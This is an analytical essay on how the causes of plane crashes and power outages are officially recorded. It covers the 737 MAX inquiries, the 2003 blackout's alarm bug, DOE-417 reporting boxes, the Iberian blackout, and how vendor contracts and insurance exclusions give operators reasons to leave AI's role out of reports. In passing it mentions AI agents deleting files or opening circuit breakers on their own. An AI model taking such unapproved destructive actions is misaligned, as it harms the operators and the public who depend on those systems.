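### Indonesia's nine contributing factors

According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators worked under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Annex 13 sets the international rules for accident inquiries, which aim to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The 322-page final report, published a year after the crash, lists 89 findings but no single cause (Bellamy, 2019).

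Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists nine factors that contributed to the crash, including the decision to make MCAS rely on a single sensor and the airline's failure to record the previous flight's problems properly in the aircraft's log.

The maintenance faults were real. AVweb's *Lion Air* reports that the sensor was miscalibrated by 21 degrees and that investigators could not determine whether anyone had tested it properly after installing it. The previous crew did not report having had to switch off the stabiliser motor, so the next crew took off unaware of the problem. Multiple alerts, repeated MCAS commands and radio calls then distracted them. On the day the report came out, the FAA revoked the certificate of Xtra Aerospace, the Florida repair shop that had miscalibrated the sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for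 Lion Air crash* (2019).

Boeing was therefore right that a properly maintained aircraft would probably not have crashed that day. But sensors fail for many reasons, and an aircraft should survive the failure of one. Better maintenance at Lion Air could not have protected flight 302, which used a different aircraft and had a different kind of sensor failure. Only a change to MCAS would have removed the danger to both flights.

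The Indonesian report also shows that government investigators can publish findings that embarrass an airline from their own country. Because they criticized Lion Air too, their criticism of Boeing was harder to dismiss as national loyalty.

### Ethiopia's report and its critics

Ethiopian investigators published their final report in December 2022. They named a single probable cause, the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, and the contributing factors they listed were all related to MCAS too. The Indonesian investigators had listed nine factors.

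The BEA agreed with them about MCAS but objected that they had largely ignored the crew. In its view, the pilots' mistakes began before MCAS first activated. When a false stall warning started just after take-off, the captain should have disconnected the automatic throttle and left the autopilot off. Instead, he tried three times to engage the autopilot, and the engines stayed at take-off power for the rest of the flight. The resulting speed increased the force needed to move the controls. The first officer had only 300 hours of flying experience and appeared overwhelmed. The BEA also criticised the airline for sending its pilots the information about MCAS through a tablet system that could not check whether they had understood it.

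These objections don't justify Boeing's early account of the Lion Air crash. Without MCAS, the crew of flight 302 would have faced a false warning and too much speed, but they could still have controlled the aircraft. Their mistakes left them less able to recover once MCAS activated, so the mistakes are a plausible contributing cause.

The inquiry's position in government gives some reason to suspect a motive. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) promises independent investigations but states that the bureau is responsible to the Ministry of Transport and Logistics. The state owns Ethiopian Airlines. The transport minister presented the findings to reporters and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ethiopia Reiterates Boeing Max Crash Due to Unfit Safety Feature* (2022), told them everyone involved had been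 correctly certified.

The bureau also handled the criticism badly. Under Annex 13, a country that comments on a draft can insist that its comments be appended to the final report. The NTSB (2022), the independent US accident board, published its comments on its own website after Ethiopia left them out. The BEA complained that the report linked to the wrong version of its comments and omitted parts of the cockpit recording that revealed the first officer's difficulties. This doesn't prove that the bureau was protecting the airline. Its investigators may have believed that, after two crashes and months of attention to the pilots, the only important lesson was about MCAS.

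The critics had national interests of their own. The NTSB represented the country that built and certified the aircraft, and its advisers on the case included Boeing and the FAA. France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival, so the BEA had no obvious reason to protect Boeing, although the French company Safran helps make the MAX's engines. The two agencies' similar concerns about the crew are therefore significant. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) reports that the French objections followed the American ones within days.

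The investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The BEA accepted tests showing that something, probably a bird, had broken the vane off the sensor. In further comments in January 2023, the NTSB objected that Ethiopia had instead blamed electrical problems dating from the aircraft's production. A bird strike is a conventional cause that harms nobody's reputation, while a production fault would be Boeing's responsibility. The tests came from the sensor's manufacturer, which also had an interest in the outcome.

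### An independent board with the manufacturer in the room

The NTSB avoids the Ethiopian bureau's most obvious problem because it does not answer to a transport ministry. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975, and it has no approvals of its own to defend. Courts may not use the board's conclusions about cause as evidence in damages suits, which somewhat reduces what those conclusions can cost a company.

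But the board is small, and nobody understands a new aircraft as well as its manufacturer, so it relies on the "party system". After a crash in the United States, it invites organisations such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union to supply technical experts, and the FAA is entitled to take part. The experts help collect facts under the board's supervision. Lawyers and insurers may not join them. The parties can propose findings at the end, but the board's own staff write the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause.

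*Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study the board commissioned from the research organisation RAND, warned that this system creates conflicts of interest because a company helping to find the cause of a crash may also face lawsuits over it. A party's experts can learn early which facts threaten their employer, and can influence which explanations the investigators pursue. The risk is greatest in major accidents, when the potential damages are large and the technology is complex. RAND urged the board to make more use of independent specialists, such as those at universities and government laboratories, but did not recommend abolishing the system.

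The inquiry into flight 302 illustrates the dependence that worried RAND. The BEA argued that the pilots had probably missed two warning messages about unreliable speed and altitude. The flight recorder did not store these messages, so investigators calculated that they must have appeared, then confirmed this in Boeing's engineering simulator. The result may be sound, but it supported criticism of the crew and relied partly on equipment from Boeing, which had the most to gain from that criticism.

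The NTSB criticised Boeing despite the company's involvement. In September 2019, the board found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to an MCAS failure within four seconds and had not accounted for the many other alerts they would face. That finding undermined the argument Boeing and the FAA had relied on since the first crash.

The NTSB can also punish a party that tries to influence the public account of an accident. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and Boeing joined the inquiry as a party. That June a Boeing executive gave reporters unpublished details of the investigation and speculated about the cause. The NTSB then cut off Boeing's access to the information it was gathering, but kept the company as a party because it still needed Boeing's help.

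## Power outages and the rules that sort their causes

Power cuts are far too common for each to get its own inquiry, as a plane crash usually does. For most of them, someone at the utility records the official cause by picking a code from a fixed list. Governments investigate only the largest blackouts, and those inquiries show how much a code can leave out.

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, where power lines run by the utility FirstEnergy touched trees, a conventional cause. But the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room had also failed, and the operators did not know. The software was not AI, but an AI component's failure could go unnoticed in the same way when there is a visible physical cause.

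### Trees and a silent alarm

Control rooms rely on alarms because nobody can watch thousands of measurements at once. FirstEnergy's alarms came from XA/21, an energy management system made by General Electric (GE). The table lists the afternoon's events as described in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
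| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls, with no warning to the operators |
| 14:41 | The server running it fails and hands the stalled program to a backup |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | A first major line touches a tree and shuts off |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree and shuts off |
| 15:41 | A third does the same |
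| 15:42 | A control room operator tells the computer staff about the alarms |
| 16:06 | An overloaded fourth line shuts off, and the failure spreads beyond Ohio |

The task force concluded that FirstEnergy's three lines failed because the trees had grown too tall. FirstEnergy could have blamed the heat, since hot lines sag, but the temperature was 31°C, which is normal for August. The first line was carrying only 44% of its rated load when it failed, and the second and third were also within their limits.

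With working alarms, the operators would have known that they were losing lines. Instead they discounted phone calls from neighbouring grid companies because the information did not match their own screens. The task force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06 could have prevented the wider blackout. Better-informed operators would not necessarily have done so, because FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for cutting demand and the amount they needed to cut grew quickly as each line failed. The alarm failure was very probably a contributing cause, but working alarms might not have prevented the blackout.

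### What FirstEnergy said, and when the bug came out

Within three days of the blackout, FirstEnergy had admitted that it missed the line failures because its alarm system was not working (Shepard 2003, *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout*). A spokesman also said there had been signs of instability outside FirstEnergy's territory three hours earlier, but would not say where.

In early September the company's chairman, Peter Burg, made a similar argument to a congressional committee. AP's *Blackout was beyond control of operators, FirstEnergy says* quotes his claim that "our system was still stable" even after the line failures. FirstEnergy gave the committee a list of problems on other companies' networks, and Burg compared the Midwest grid to a boxer weakened by earlier blows.

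The task force concluded that earlier conditions elsewhere did not directly cause the blackout, rejecting the part of this account that helped FirstEnergy most. It based this on modelling which showed that at 15:05, just before the first line failed, the system could have survived the loss of any one of more than 800 components. Burg was right that several things had to go wrong, but most of them were FirstEnergy's responsibility.

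Finding the flaw in the alarm software took much longer. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes how staff from GE, FirstEnergy and the consultancy KEMA searched about a million lines of code and reproduced the crash in a laboratory by slowing the program down while feeding it alarms. About eight weeks after the blackout, they identified a race condition, an error that depends on the exact timing of two processes. Both had been able to write to the same data at once, which corrupted it and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The error could occur only within a window of milliseconds, and GE said it had never appeared in more than three million hours of operation.

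The public learned of the bug in early 2004. According to CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*, FirstEnergy said it had identified the problem by late October, told the task force and finished its repair on 19 November. The task force's interim report, published that same day, found that a software failure "may have contributed significantly" to the blackout, as quoted by IT World Canada. Task force members said at the time that they did not yet know whether the software had malfunctioned or FirstEnergy's computers had trouble running it. GE sent a warning and a fix to more than 100 other customers the next day.

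This sequence doesn't look like concealment. The firms told the investigators and repaired the software, although nobody told the public for about three months. FirstEnergy also had a reason to be open, because another company had made the software. But the alarm failure only partly excused FirstEnergy. Its computer staff received automatic messages about the failed servers but did not tell the control room, and after the restart they did not check with the operators that the alarms were working. Employees also told investigators that the alarms had failed before.

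### How the task force defined a cause

The task force named four groups of causes:

- FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council did not understand the weaknesses of its network.
- FirstEnergy did not recognise that its system was deteriorating.
- FirstEnergy did not keep trees away from its lines.
- The organisations overseeing the regional grid did not give effective support.

The list does not name the GE bug, which falls under the second group. There, the task force blamed FirstEnergy for lacking procedures to check its monitoring tools, test them after repairs and provide a backup. The task force left the bug out because it defined causes in terms of the organisations whose duty was to anticipate problems and prepare for them. Under this definition, a utility that relies on software is responsible for noticing when the software stops working.

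The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that set the grid's reliability standards, took the same view more bluntly. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "inanimate events" as causes, including the breakdown of the alarm software and the contact between a line and a tree. NERC saw no useful purpose in blaming a tree, because people were responsible for trimming it.

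This definition is a sensible way to prevent another blackout. Trees will always grow and software will sometimes fail, so utilities should be ready for both. It also stopped FirstEnergy from using the software as an excuse. But it can leave a vendor's product off the list of causes. If applied to an AI system, it would classify a model's bad decision as the operator's failure to supervise it, much as Amazon attributed a deletion by its agent to a misconfigured role.

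The final report on the 2003 outage could record the details because it ran to more than 200 pages. The task force described the alarm failure minute by minute and recommended that governments require every utility with XA/21 to check with GE that the flaw had been dealt with. When an outage is recorded only as a code, there is nowhere to put such details.

### The boxes on the disturbance form

American utilities must report serious grid disturbances to the Department of Energy. They used Form OE-417 for many years and now use its successor, DOE-417. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Form DOE-417 Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*, approved until May 2027, has these boxes for the cause:

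- unknown
- physical attack, or the threat of one
- vandalism, theft or suspicious activity
- cyber event
- fuel supply problem
- loss or failure of a generator
- failure of transmission equipment
- failure at a high-voltage substation or switchyard
- weather or natural disaster
- operator action(s)
- other

The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE-417 Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report* has no box that mentions software, automation or AI, and none for trees. Its instructions describe events in the cyber category as attacks, so the cyber boxes would not fit an alarm program that stalled by itself or a model that made a poor forecast.

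Suppose an AI model underestimates the next day's demand, too few power stations run, and operators cut off some customers to protect the grid. The utility could truthfully tick "operator action(s)", because operators made the cuts, or it could tick "other" and add a comment about the forecast. It could also tick both, since the form allows more than one cause. But someone who later counted the ticks would not find an AI-involved incident in any of these cases.

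The form also has a space for a written account, where a utility can describe an AI system's role in as much detail as it likes. Knowingly giving false information is a crime. But the instructions ask for the cause only "as appropriate", and a short account might leave out the forecast without containing anything false. The department can withhold the account from the public if it contains trade secrets or sensitive details about infrastructure.

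The short deadline adds to the problem, because utilities must send the department a final report within 72 hours, and GE and FirstEnergy needed about eight weeks to find their bug. A utility should file an update if it learns something significant, but if the cause emerges months later, someone has to remember to reopen a finished report.

One reporting trigger that comes closer to the 2003 failure requires utilities to file if a staffed control centre completely loses its ability to monitor or control the grid for at least 30 minutes. FirstEnergy's alarm failure might not have qualified by itself, because the rest of the system was still collecting valid data. Both servers were down twice, but only for 14 and 13 minutes. A silent fault in one function can therefore go unreported unless customers lose power.

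NERC, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, has a more detailed scheme for analysing events. Its codes fall under headings such as design, equipment, individual human performance, management, communication and training. One of the equipment codes is for software failure, which would cover the GE bug. That code fits less well when an AI model runs as its designers intended but misjudges a situation, as Cruise's software did. An analyst might code such a case as a design problem or as poor supervision, and either could be right. But none of the headings is specific to AI or automated decisions, so the AI's part would again be visible only in the written analysis.

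Utilities would need a definition of AI to use a new box for it, and many would tick the box only if they already suspected that AI had contributed to the outage. It might be better to ask whether an AI system was in use in the affected part of the grid, whatever caused the outage. America's crash-reporting rule for cars with driver assistance already works this way.

### Joe Weiss and the missing "cyber" label

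Joe Weiss, an engineer who has worked on control-system security for decades, argues that the electricity industry routinely records cyber incidents as ordinary faults. He makes this case with Eilts and Lynn in *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?* (2026). Weiss counts any failure of electronic communication that affects a system's data or availability as a cyber incident, even if nobody intended it.

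Weiss's most useful evidence comes from the disturbance reports. He counts more than 200 cases since 2018 in which a control centre completely lost monitoring or control for at least 30 minutes. The Department of Energy categorised fewer than five of them as cyber-related, but Weiss thinks all of them should be.

The count is better evidence of a difference in definitions than of misreporting. If the instructions describe cyber events as attacks, a utility with a broken communications link has good reason to leave the box empty. Two NERC papers from 2025 name the problem in their titles, a communication failure between control centres in one and a faulty GPS clock in the other. An engineer could learn what went wrong from either, although Weiss criticises both for not using the word "cyber". Control Global's earlier article *NERC Cyber Security Incident Reporting Is Obscuring The Truth* complains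 that NERC's authors had "carefully" avoided the term, though that is different from hiding a fault.

Weiss's larger figures are harder to accept. He says his private database contains nearly 20 million control-system cyber incidents that killed more than 30,000 people. Outsiders can't check it, and a total that large must depend on a very broad definition of a cyber incident. He also treats the 737 MAX crashes as cyber incidents because the flight software received a false sensor reading, though many engineers would call the crashes a design failure.

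He is more persuasive on why staff attribute incidents to ordinary causes. Calling an incident "cyber" can trigger reports to outside bodies, affect insurance and credit ratings, and delay a restart. Darrell Eilts, the chief information officer of New Orleans's water utility, argues that staff can miss a cyber cause even without these motives. Operations staff can tell when a process is behaving oddly but are trained to check the equipment first. Security staff think of cyber causes but don't know what normal operation looks like. He says the people best placed to detect the problem are therefore "structurally prevented from naming it". AI could widen this gap because it adds a third kind of specialist, whom neither group may think to call.

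People can also mistake an ordinary error for a cyberattack. In 2021, officials announced a cyberattack on the water system in Oldsmar, Florida. According to Weiss, it was an operator's mistake, yet it prompted federal regulators to propose security requirements. Calling an incident an attack can also be convenient if it supports a case for new rules or spending.

### When "weather" improves a utility's record

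Regulators often judge a utility by how many minutes of power its average customer loses in a year. The score usually leaves out extreme days, because most people would think it unfair to punish a company for a hurricane. How a regulator identifies those days determines whether the utility gains anything by recording "weather" as the cause of an outage.

A widely used standard, IEEE 1366, ignores the cause. The utility takes its daily outage minutes per customer for the past five years and calculates the natural logarithm of each day's figure. If α is the mean of those logarithms and β is their standard deviation, any day is a "major event day" when its outage minutes exceed

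exp(α + 2.5β)

For a utility with α = −2 and β = 1.5, the threshold is exp(−2 + 3.75) = exp(1.75), or about 5.8 minutes. On a typical day, its average customer loses power for exp(−2) minutes, or about 8 seconds, so a day must be more than 40 times worse than usual to qualify. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, about 2.3 days a year will qualify.

Other rules depend on an outage's cause. New York defines a major storm as a period of adverse weather in which at least 10% of customers in an operating area lose power or some customers are without it for at least 24 hours. The state's regulator can reduce a utility's revenue for missing reliability targets, which exclude major storms.

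The next table applies both rules to three invented days at a utility with the 5.8-minute threshold and a single operating area. No outage lasts 24 hours.

| Customers who lose power | Average length | Minutes per customer | IEEE 1366 | New York's storm rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 60 minutes | 7.2 | Excluded, whatever the cause | Excluded only if the cause is a storm |
| 12% | 40 minutes | 4.8 | Counted, whatever the cause | Excluded only if the cause is a storm |
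| 5% | 40 minutes | 2.0 | Counted, whatever the cause | Counted, whatever the cause |

The cause the utility reports doesn't affect its score under IEEE 1366, whether it is wind, a squirrel or an AI system. Under New York's rule, attributing the outages to a storm removes 7.2 minutes from the score on the first day and 4.8 on the second, but nothing on the third.

IEEE 1366 does create a different temptation, because a day with 5.7 minutes counts in full while a day with 5.9 is excluded. A utility close to the threshold can therefore improve its score by finding a few more seconds of outage. This gives it a reason to measure the damage generously, but not to misstate the cause.

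A financial motive does not prove that utilities act on it. A utility that reported a storm on a calm day would probably be caught, because a regulator can compare the claim with public weather records. The storm label is easy to defend on a windy day, even if something else made the outage worse. If an automated switching system makes a mistake during a gale and cuts off twice as many customers as the wind alone would have, "storm" is still a true cause. The utility has little reason to look for another cause, since finding one could put those minutes back into its score. Weiss's figures don't show how often this happens, because they concern the cyber label and not weather.

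### Three accounts of the Iberian blackout

Shortly after 12:30 Spanish time on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Nobody has attributed the blackout to AI, but it is relevant here because three parties with different interests each explained it by emphasising the causes for which they were least responsible.

All three agreed that voltage had risen too high. Generators disconnect automatically when voltage exceeds a safe limit, and here each disconnection raised the voltage further and caused more disconnections. The three disagreed about who should have controlled the voltage.

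Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, blamed power stations. It argued that conventional plants had not absorbed as much reactive power as the rules required. (Reactive power moves back and forth in the grid without doing useful work, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.) It also complained that some plants had disconnected too early. It defended its own planning for that day.

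The large generating companies blamed the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. Through their trade association, they argued that their plants had followed the rules, and that Red Eléctrica was responsible for scheduling enough plants to control the voltage but had scheduled too few.

The Spanish government's June 2025 report criticised the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, for not replacing a plant that had become unavailable the evening before, and the generators for controlling voltage poorly and in some cases disconnecting improperly. The government had interests too. Ministers were defending an energy policy based on wind and solar power, so an explanation about voltage control suited them better than one about renewable energy. The state also owns 20% of Red Eléctrica's parent company, which makes the report's criticism of the operator more credible.

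An expert panel convened by the association of European grid operators published a factual report in October 2025 and a final one in 2026. The panel established that the blackout spread through a cascade of excessive voltage and automatic disconnections. It attributed the blackout to a combination of factors, including oscillations in the grid, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and the rapid loss of generation. These findings partly supported both Red Eléctrica and the generators, and neither could claim that the other was the sole cause. The panel's task was to explain the event and recommend improvements, so it left regulators and courts to decide who should pay. Its members came largely from grid operators and regulators, which might have made them more lenient toward Red Eléctrica, though they did not clear it.

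The parties could argue about responsibility because they had measurements of voltage and power and records of when plants disconnected. The equipment followed known settings, so engineers could compare what each plant did with what it should have done. If an AI system had been involved, they would also have needed to know the model's inputs and recommendations.

### Whether utilities could reconstruct an AI system's part

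No official inquiry appears to have publicly traced a grid outage to an AI component. This could be because AI has caused very few. Utilities use it mainly for jobs such as forecasting demand and deciding which equipment to maintain first, where it usually affects the grid only through a person or another system. But the public record would look the same if AI had contributed to some outages and nobody had kept the evidence.

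Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, cites an expert who believes that most utilities could not work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, how it had acted and why. This is one person's judgement and may be too pessimistic about the systems that matter most, but it is plausible. Utilities have long recorded voltages and switch positions because engineers need them after every fault, but few have had a reason to keep each version of a forecasting model and the data behind each forecast.

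GE found the 2003 fault, which lasted milliseconds, because it had the exact program, could feed it similar alarms and could repeat the test until the program failed. A utility that buys an AI service may have none of these advantages, especially if the vendor has replaced the model since the outage.

Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports that the state's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities on 17 September 2026 to list every use of AI in their operations. They have 60 days, until mid-November, to respond. They must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks for governing AI. The commission has opened an inquiry but has not completed an audit, despite the article's headline.

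The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. That covers much more than chatbots, including models that only advise. The commission's concerns include misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". Con Edison, the utility that serves New York City, said it uses AI for customer service, inspections and identifying equipment problems early.

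An inventory can't show that AI caused any particular outage, but an investigator could use it to decide which systems to check. It will go out of date as utilities add systems, unless the commission makes them update it.

The New York Power Authority, a state-owned utility, has used AI to analyse data from drones that inspect the vegetation near its lines, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. If such a system did not flag a tall tree in an image and the tree touched a line three months later, the repair crew would find burn marks on the tree, as investigators did in Ohio after the 2003 blackout, and the utility would record a tree contact. To discover the AI's part, someone would have to find the image, the system's assessment of it and the version of the model used.

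The AI might still be better than the method it replaced. FirstEnergy's staff inspected its lines from the air twice a year, and in the spring of 2003 they noted fewer problems than in previous years, a few months before three lines hit trees. So a missed tree alone doesn't show that AI made the grid less safe. To show that, the utility would need to compare records of how often the AI and human inspectors miss dangerous trees. If the tree fell in a storm that cut off more than 10% of customers, New York's storm rule would exclude the outage from the utility's reliability score, and the utility would have much less incentive to make the comparison.

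## Contracts, insurance and lawyers: what an AI finding costs

The cause assigned to an outage can expose a utility to much larger losses than a lower reliability score. If the utility bought its AI system from another firm and carries insurance, who pays for the damage may depend on whether the AI was at fault. Most operators buy their AI systems, but Amazon had built its own agent, so it had no vendor contract to consider after its December outage.

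### What vendors promise their business customers

A business using Anthropic's or OpenAI's models normally has to accept that company's standard contract. These contracts are Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (the version online in November 2026) and OpenAI's services agreement (the May 2025 text). OpenAI has since updated its agreement, but ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, found that the January 2026 version keeps the main limits on what a customer can recover.

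Both contracts make the customer responsible for judging the model's outputs. Anthropic's customers must evaluate whether an output suits their purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", before they use it. OpenAI's customers are "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". If a model recommends a wrong switch setting and an engineer applies it, the vendor can admit the recommendation was bad and still argue that the engineer's employer should have checked it. These terms therefore give the vendor a reason to blame operator error. The argument is reasonable, since the customer knows what it is using the model for and the vendor usually doesn't.

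Relying on users to review outputs is less convincing for agents, which may act before there is anything to review. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for the actions its agents take on their behalf and for providing "oversight appropriate to the task". If an agent deletes the wrong files, the customer is responsible for the deletion and may also have failed to supervise the agent.

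Anthropic provides its services "as is" and does not promise that outputs will be accurate or error-free. OpenAI uses the same phrase but makes one promise, that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. A customer could therefore gain more from attributing an incident to a conventional cause than to AI. The customer could claim that OpenAI had broken its promise if an ordinary software bug stopped a documented feature from working, but probably not if the service ran normally and the model made a poor judgement, because documentation rarely guarantees good judgement.

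Both contracts also cap a party's liability at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and neither company normally pays for lost profits or other indirect losses. Anthropic's cap applies even if the company was negligent and the damage was foreseeable, while OpenAI's does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A customer that pays $200,000 a year could therefore usually recover no more than $200,000, whether its outage cost $1 million or $100 million.

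The liability cap should make a vendor more willing to admit a fault to its customer, because the admission costs the vendor less. But it removes most of the customer's financial reason to prove that the AI was at fault, and the customer often holds the local records that would prove it.

Neither company's cap applies to its indemnity, but the indemnity covers only intellectual property. If an artist sues a customer over a picture that the model copied, the vendor will defend the customer and pay any damages, but it doesn't promise to do so if a family sues over a power cut. Customers therefore gain by blaming the model in copyright cases. Anthropic's indemnity excludes claims arising from the customer's own changes to an output, so the customer would want to show that the infringing part came from the model unaltered.

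OpenAI's standard agreement also requires the customer to cover OpenAI's losses when outsiders bring claims related to the customer's applications or content, and the cap does not apply to this either. If a utility built a control-room tool on an OpenAI model and an injured resident sued OpenAI, the utility might have to pay OpenAI's costs as well as its own, which gives it a reason not to name the model in public.

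Vendors' safety rules can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to automate high-stakes actions in critical infrastructure "without human review". ConductAtlas reports that Google Cloud changed its terms in October 2026 to bar customers from using AI agents for high-risk activities. These precautions are sensible, but a utility that reports that an agent opened a circuit breaker by itself may be admitting a breach of contract. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, such a breach also exposes the customer to claims for indirect losses. Describing the event as an operator's decision avoids the admission, and is easy to defend if somebody was nominally supervising the agent.

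The OpenAI agreement bars either party from making "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without written permission. OpenAI probably had marketing in mind when it wrote this, and the agreement lets a customer disclose confidential information when the law requires it. But a cautious lawyer might still remove OpenAI's name from a customer's public post-mortem. Both companies' standard terms also send disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so a ruling that a model had failed might never become public.

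Large customers can negotiate better terms. OpenAI's terms for US government agencies, approved in April 2026, drop the customer's indemnity and the arbitration clause. They also lift the cap for injury or death caused by the company's negligence, but keep the 12-month cap for most other losses. Bargaining power explains only part of this, because federal law restricts the indemnities that agencies can give. Software companies were capping their liability long before they sold AI, because a firm that charges a customer a few hundred thousand dollars cannot afford to guarantee that customer's whole business. The caps do not bind injured outsiders, who never signed the contract and may be able to sue the maker directly.

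### The exclusions insurers have added

For years, most insurance policies did not mention AI, so they often covered losses from it. Policyholders with this "silent" cover have no insurance reason to care whether AI contributed to a loss. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, most of insurers' exposure to AI agents still comes from silent cover.

In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to commercial general liability policies, which cover claims that other people bring against a business. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes what each one removes:

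| Form | Cover it removes for losses arising out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the cover for products sold and work completed |

When an insurer adopts one of these forms, its policyholders have a new reason to care which system failed. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", quotes the definition of generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses. A coding agent clearly fits, but it's unclear whether a model that forecasts electricity demand does, because a forecast may not count as a response. A utility could truthfully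 list that model as AI for New York's regulator, which uses a broader definition, and tell its insurer that the exclusion doesn't apply.

The words "arising out of" may matter even more than the definition. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. American courts often read the phrase broadly in other policies. If they do so here, a policyholder that attributes an incident to a fallen tree, a tired operator and an AI system could lose its cover just as if it had blamed the AI alone. It would keep its cover only if its account left out the AI, so it would be penalised for giving the most complete explanation.

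Some insurers have gone further, including W.R. Berkley, which in 2025 introduced an exclusion it calls "absolute" for policies that protect company directors, professionals and the managers of benefit plans. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) quotes the exclusion, which removes cover for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. Its definition of AI begins with "any machine-based system". Insurance Journal reports that the exclusion applies even when a policyholder fails to notice that another party's content came from AI.

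Because the exclusion applies to alleged use of AI, a company's directors might lose their insurance cover if a shareholder blames AI in a lawsuit, even before anyone has established what happened. The directors would then have reason to dispute that AI was involved, whether or not it was.

Nobody seems to know how widely insurers use these exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, had seen more insurers filing with state regulators to use the forms, and expected rapid adoption. The Legal Intelligencer advised policyholders in May to expect the exclusions to become more standard, though not all insurers had adopted them. The law firm Fenwick says that when insurers have clarified their position on AI, they have more often excluded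 it than explicitly covered it.

The wording is also largely untested, and McMullin said no bellwether case showed how courts would interpret the exclusions. Most AI lawsuits have concerned matters such as copyright, privacy, discrimination and statements to investors, so courts may take even longer to consider an exclusion after a physical failure.

Lam defends the exclusions by arguing that, without them, an insurer that can't price a risk might refuse to insure the customer at all. McMullin thinks some insurers will hesitate to use them because harsh exclusions make a policy less attractive, and that others will cover AI for an extra premium.

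### A $30 million outage

Suppose an outage costs a utility $30 million of its own money. The utility has ample property insurance, but the policy has an AI exclusion, and its contract with the AI vendor caps liability at $2 million. These figures are invented. The exclusion is also an assumption, since Verisk's forms apply to liability policies, not to a company's own losses. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, notes that property or cyber policies may still cover AI-related business interruptions.

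Ignoring any deductible, the official cause would divide the loss as follows.

| Official cause | Insurer pays | Vendor pays | Utility bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment fault | $30 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI fault | Nothing | At most $2 million | At least $28 million |

An AI finding therefore costs the utility at least $28 million. The incentive comes from the exclusion and the cap together. Without the exclusion, the insurer would pay with or without an AI finding. Without the cap, the utility could in principle recover the whole $30 million from the vendor, although "as is" terms would make that difficult.

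In the decision rule A > C + pF, A is $28 million and C is zero. If exposure would only put the utility where an honest report would have left it, with the insurer taking back its $30 million and the vendor paying $2 million, F is also $28 million and the threshold (A − C)/F is 1. Reporting a conventional cause is therefore cheaper unless exposure is certain, in which case the costs are equal. A further penalty of $28 million would double F and lower the threshold to 0.5.

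A policyholder that lies about a claim can lose its cover and may face prosecution for fraud. These penalties are much harder to apply if the policyholder blames a transformer that really did fail before an AI system made the outage worse.

An AI exclusion gives the utility a reason to leave out the AI's role, but the insurer has a reason to find it, since it saves $30 million if it can prove that the exclusion applies. Spending $1 million on forensic engineers would be worthwhile if it raised the insurer's chance of proving this by more than about 3.3 percentage points. Policies usually require the policyholder to cooperate with an investigation, so the insurer can ask for logs that a journalist would never see.

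This check can fail because, under American law, an insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so missing evidence favours the policyholder. A utility that keeps its AI system's logs for only a week may receive a payout that the logs would have let the insurer refuse, and that payout could far exceed the savings on storage. Insurers could respond by making longer retention a condition of cover.

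The insurer also gains from exaggerating the AI's role. If AI need only be one contributing factor, the insurer's engineers have reason to look for any model connected with the event, including a chatbot that helped write the maintenance schedule. A conclusion that AI was involved should then get as much scrutiny as the utility's claim that it was not.

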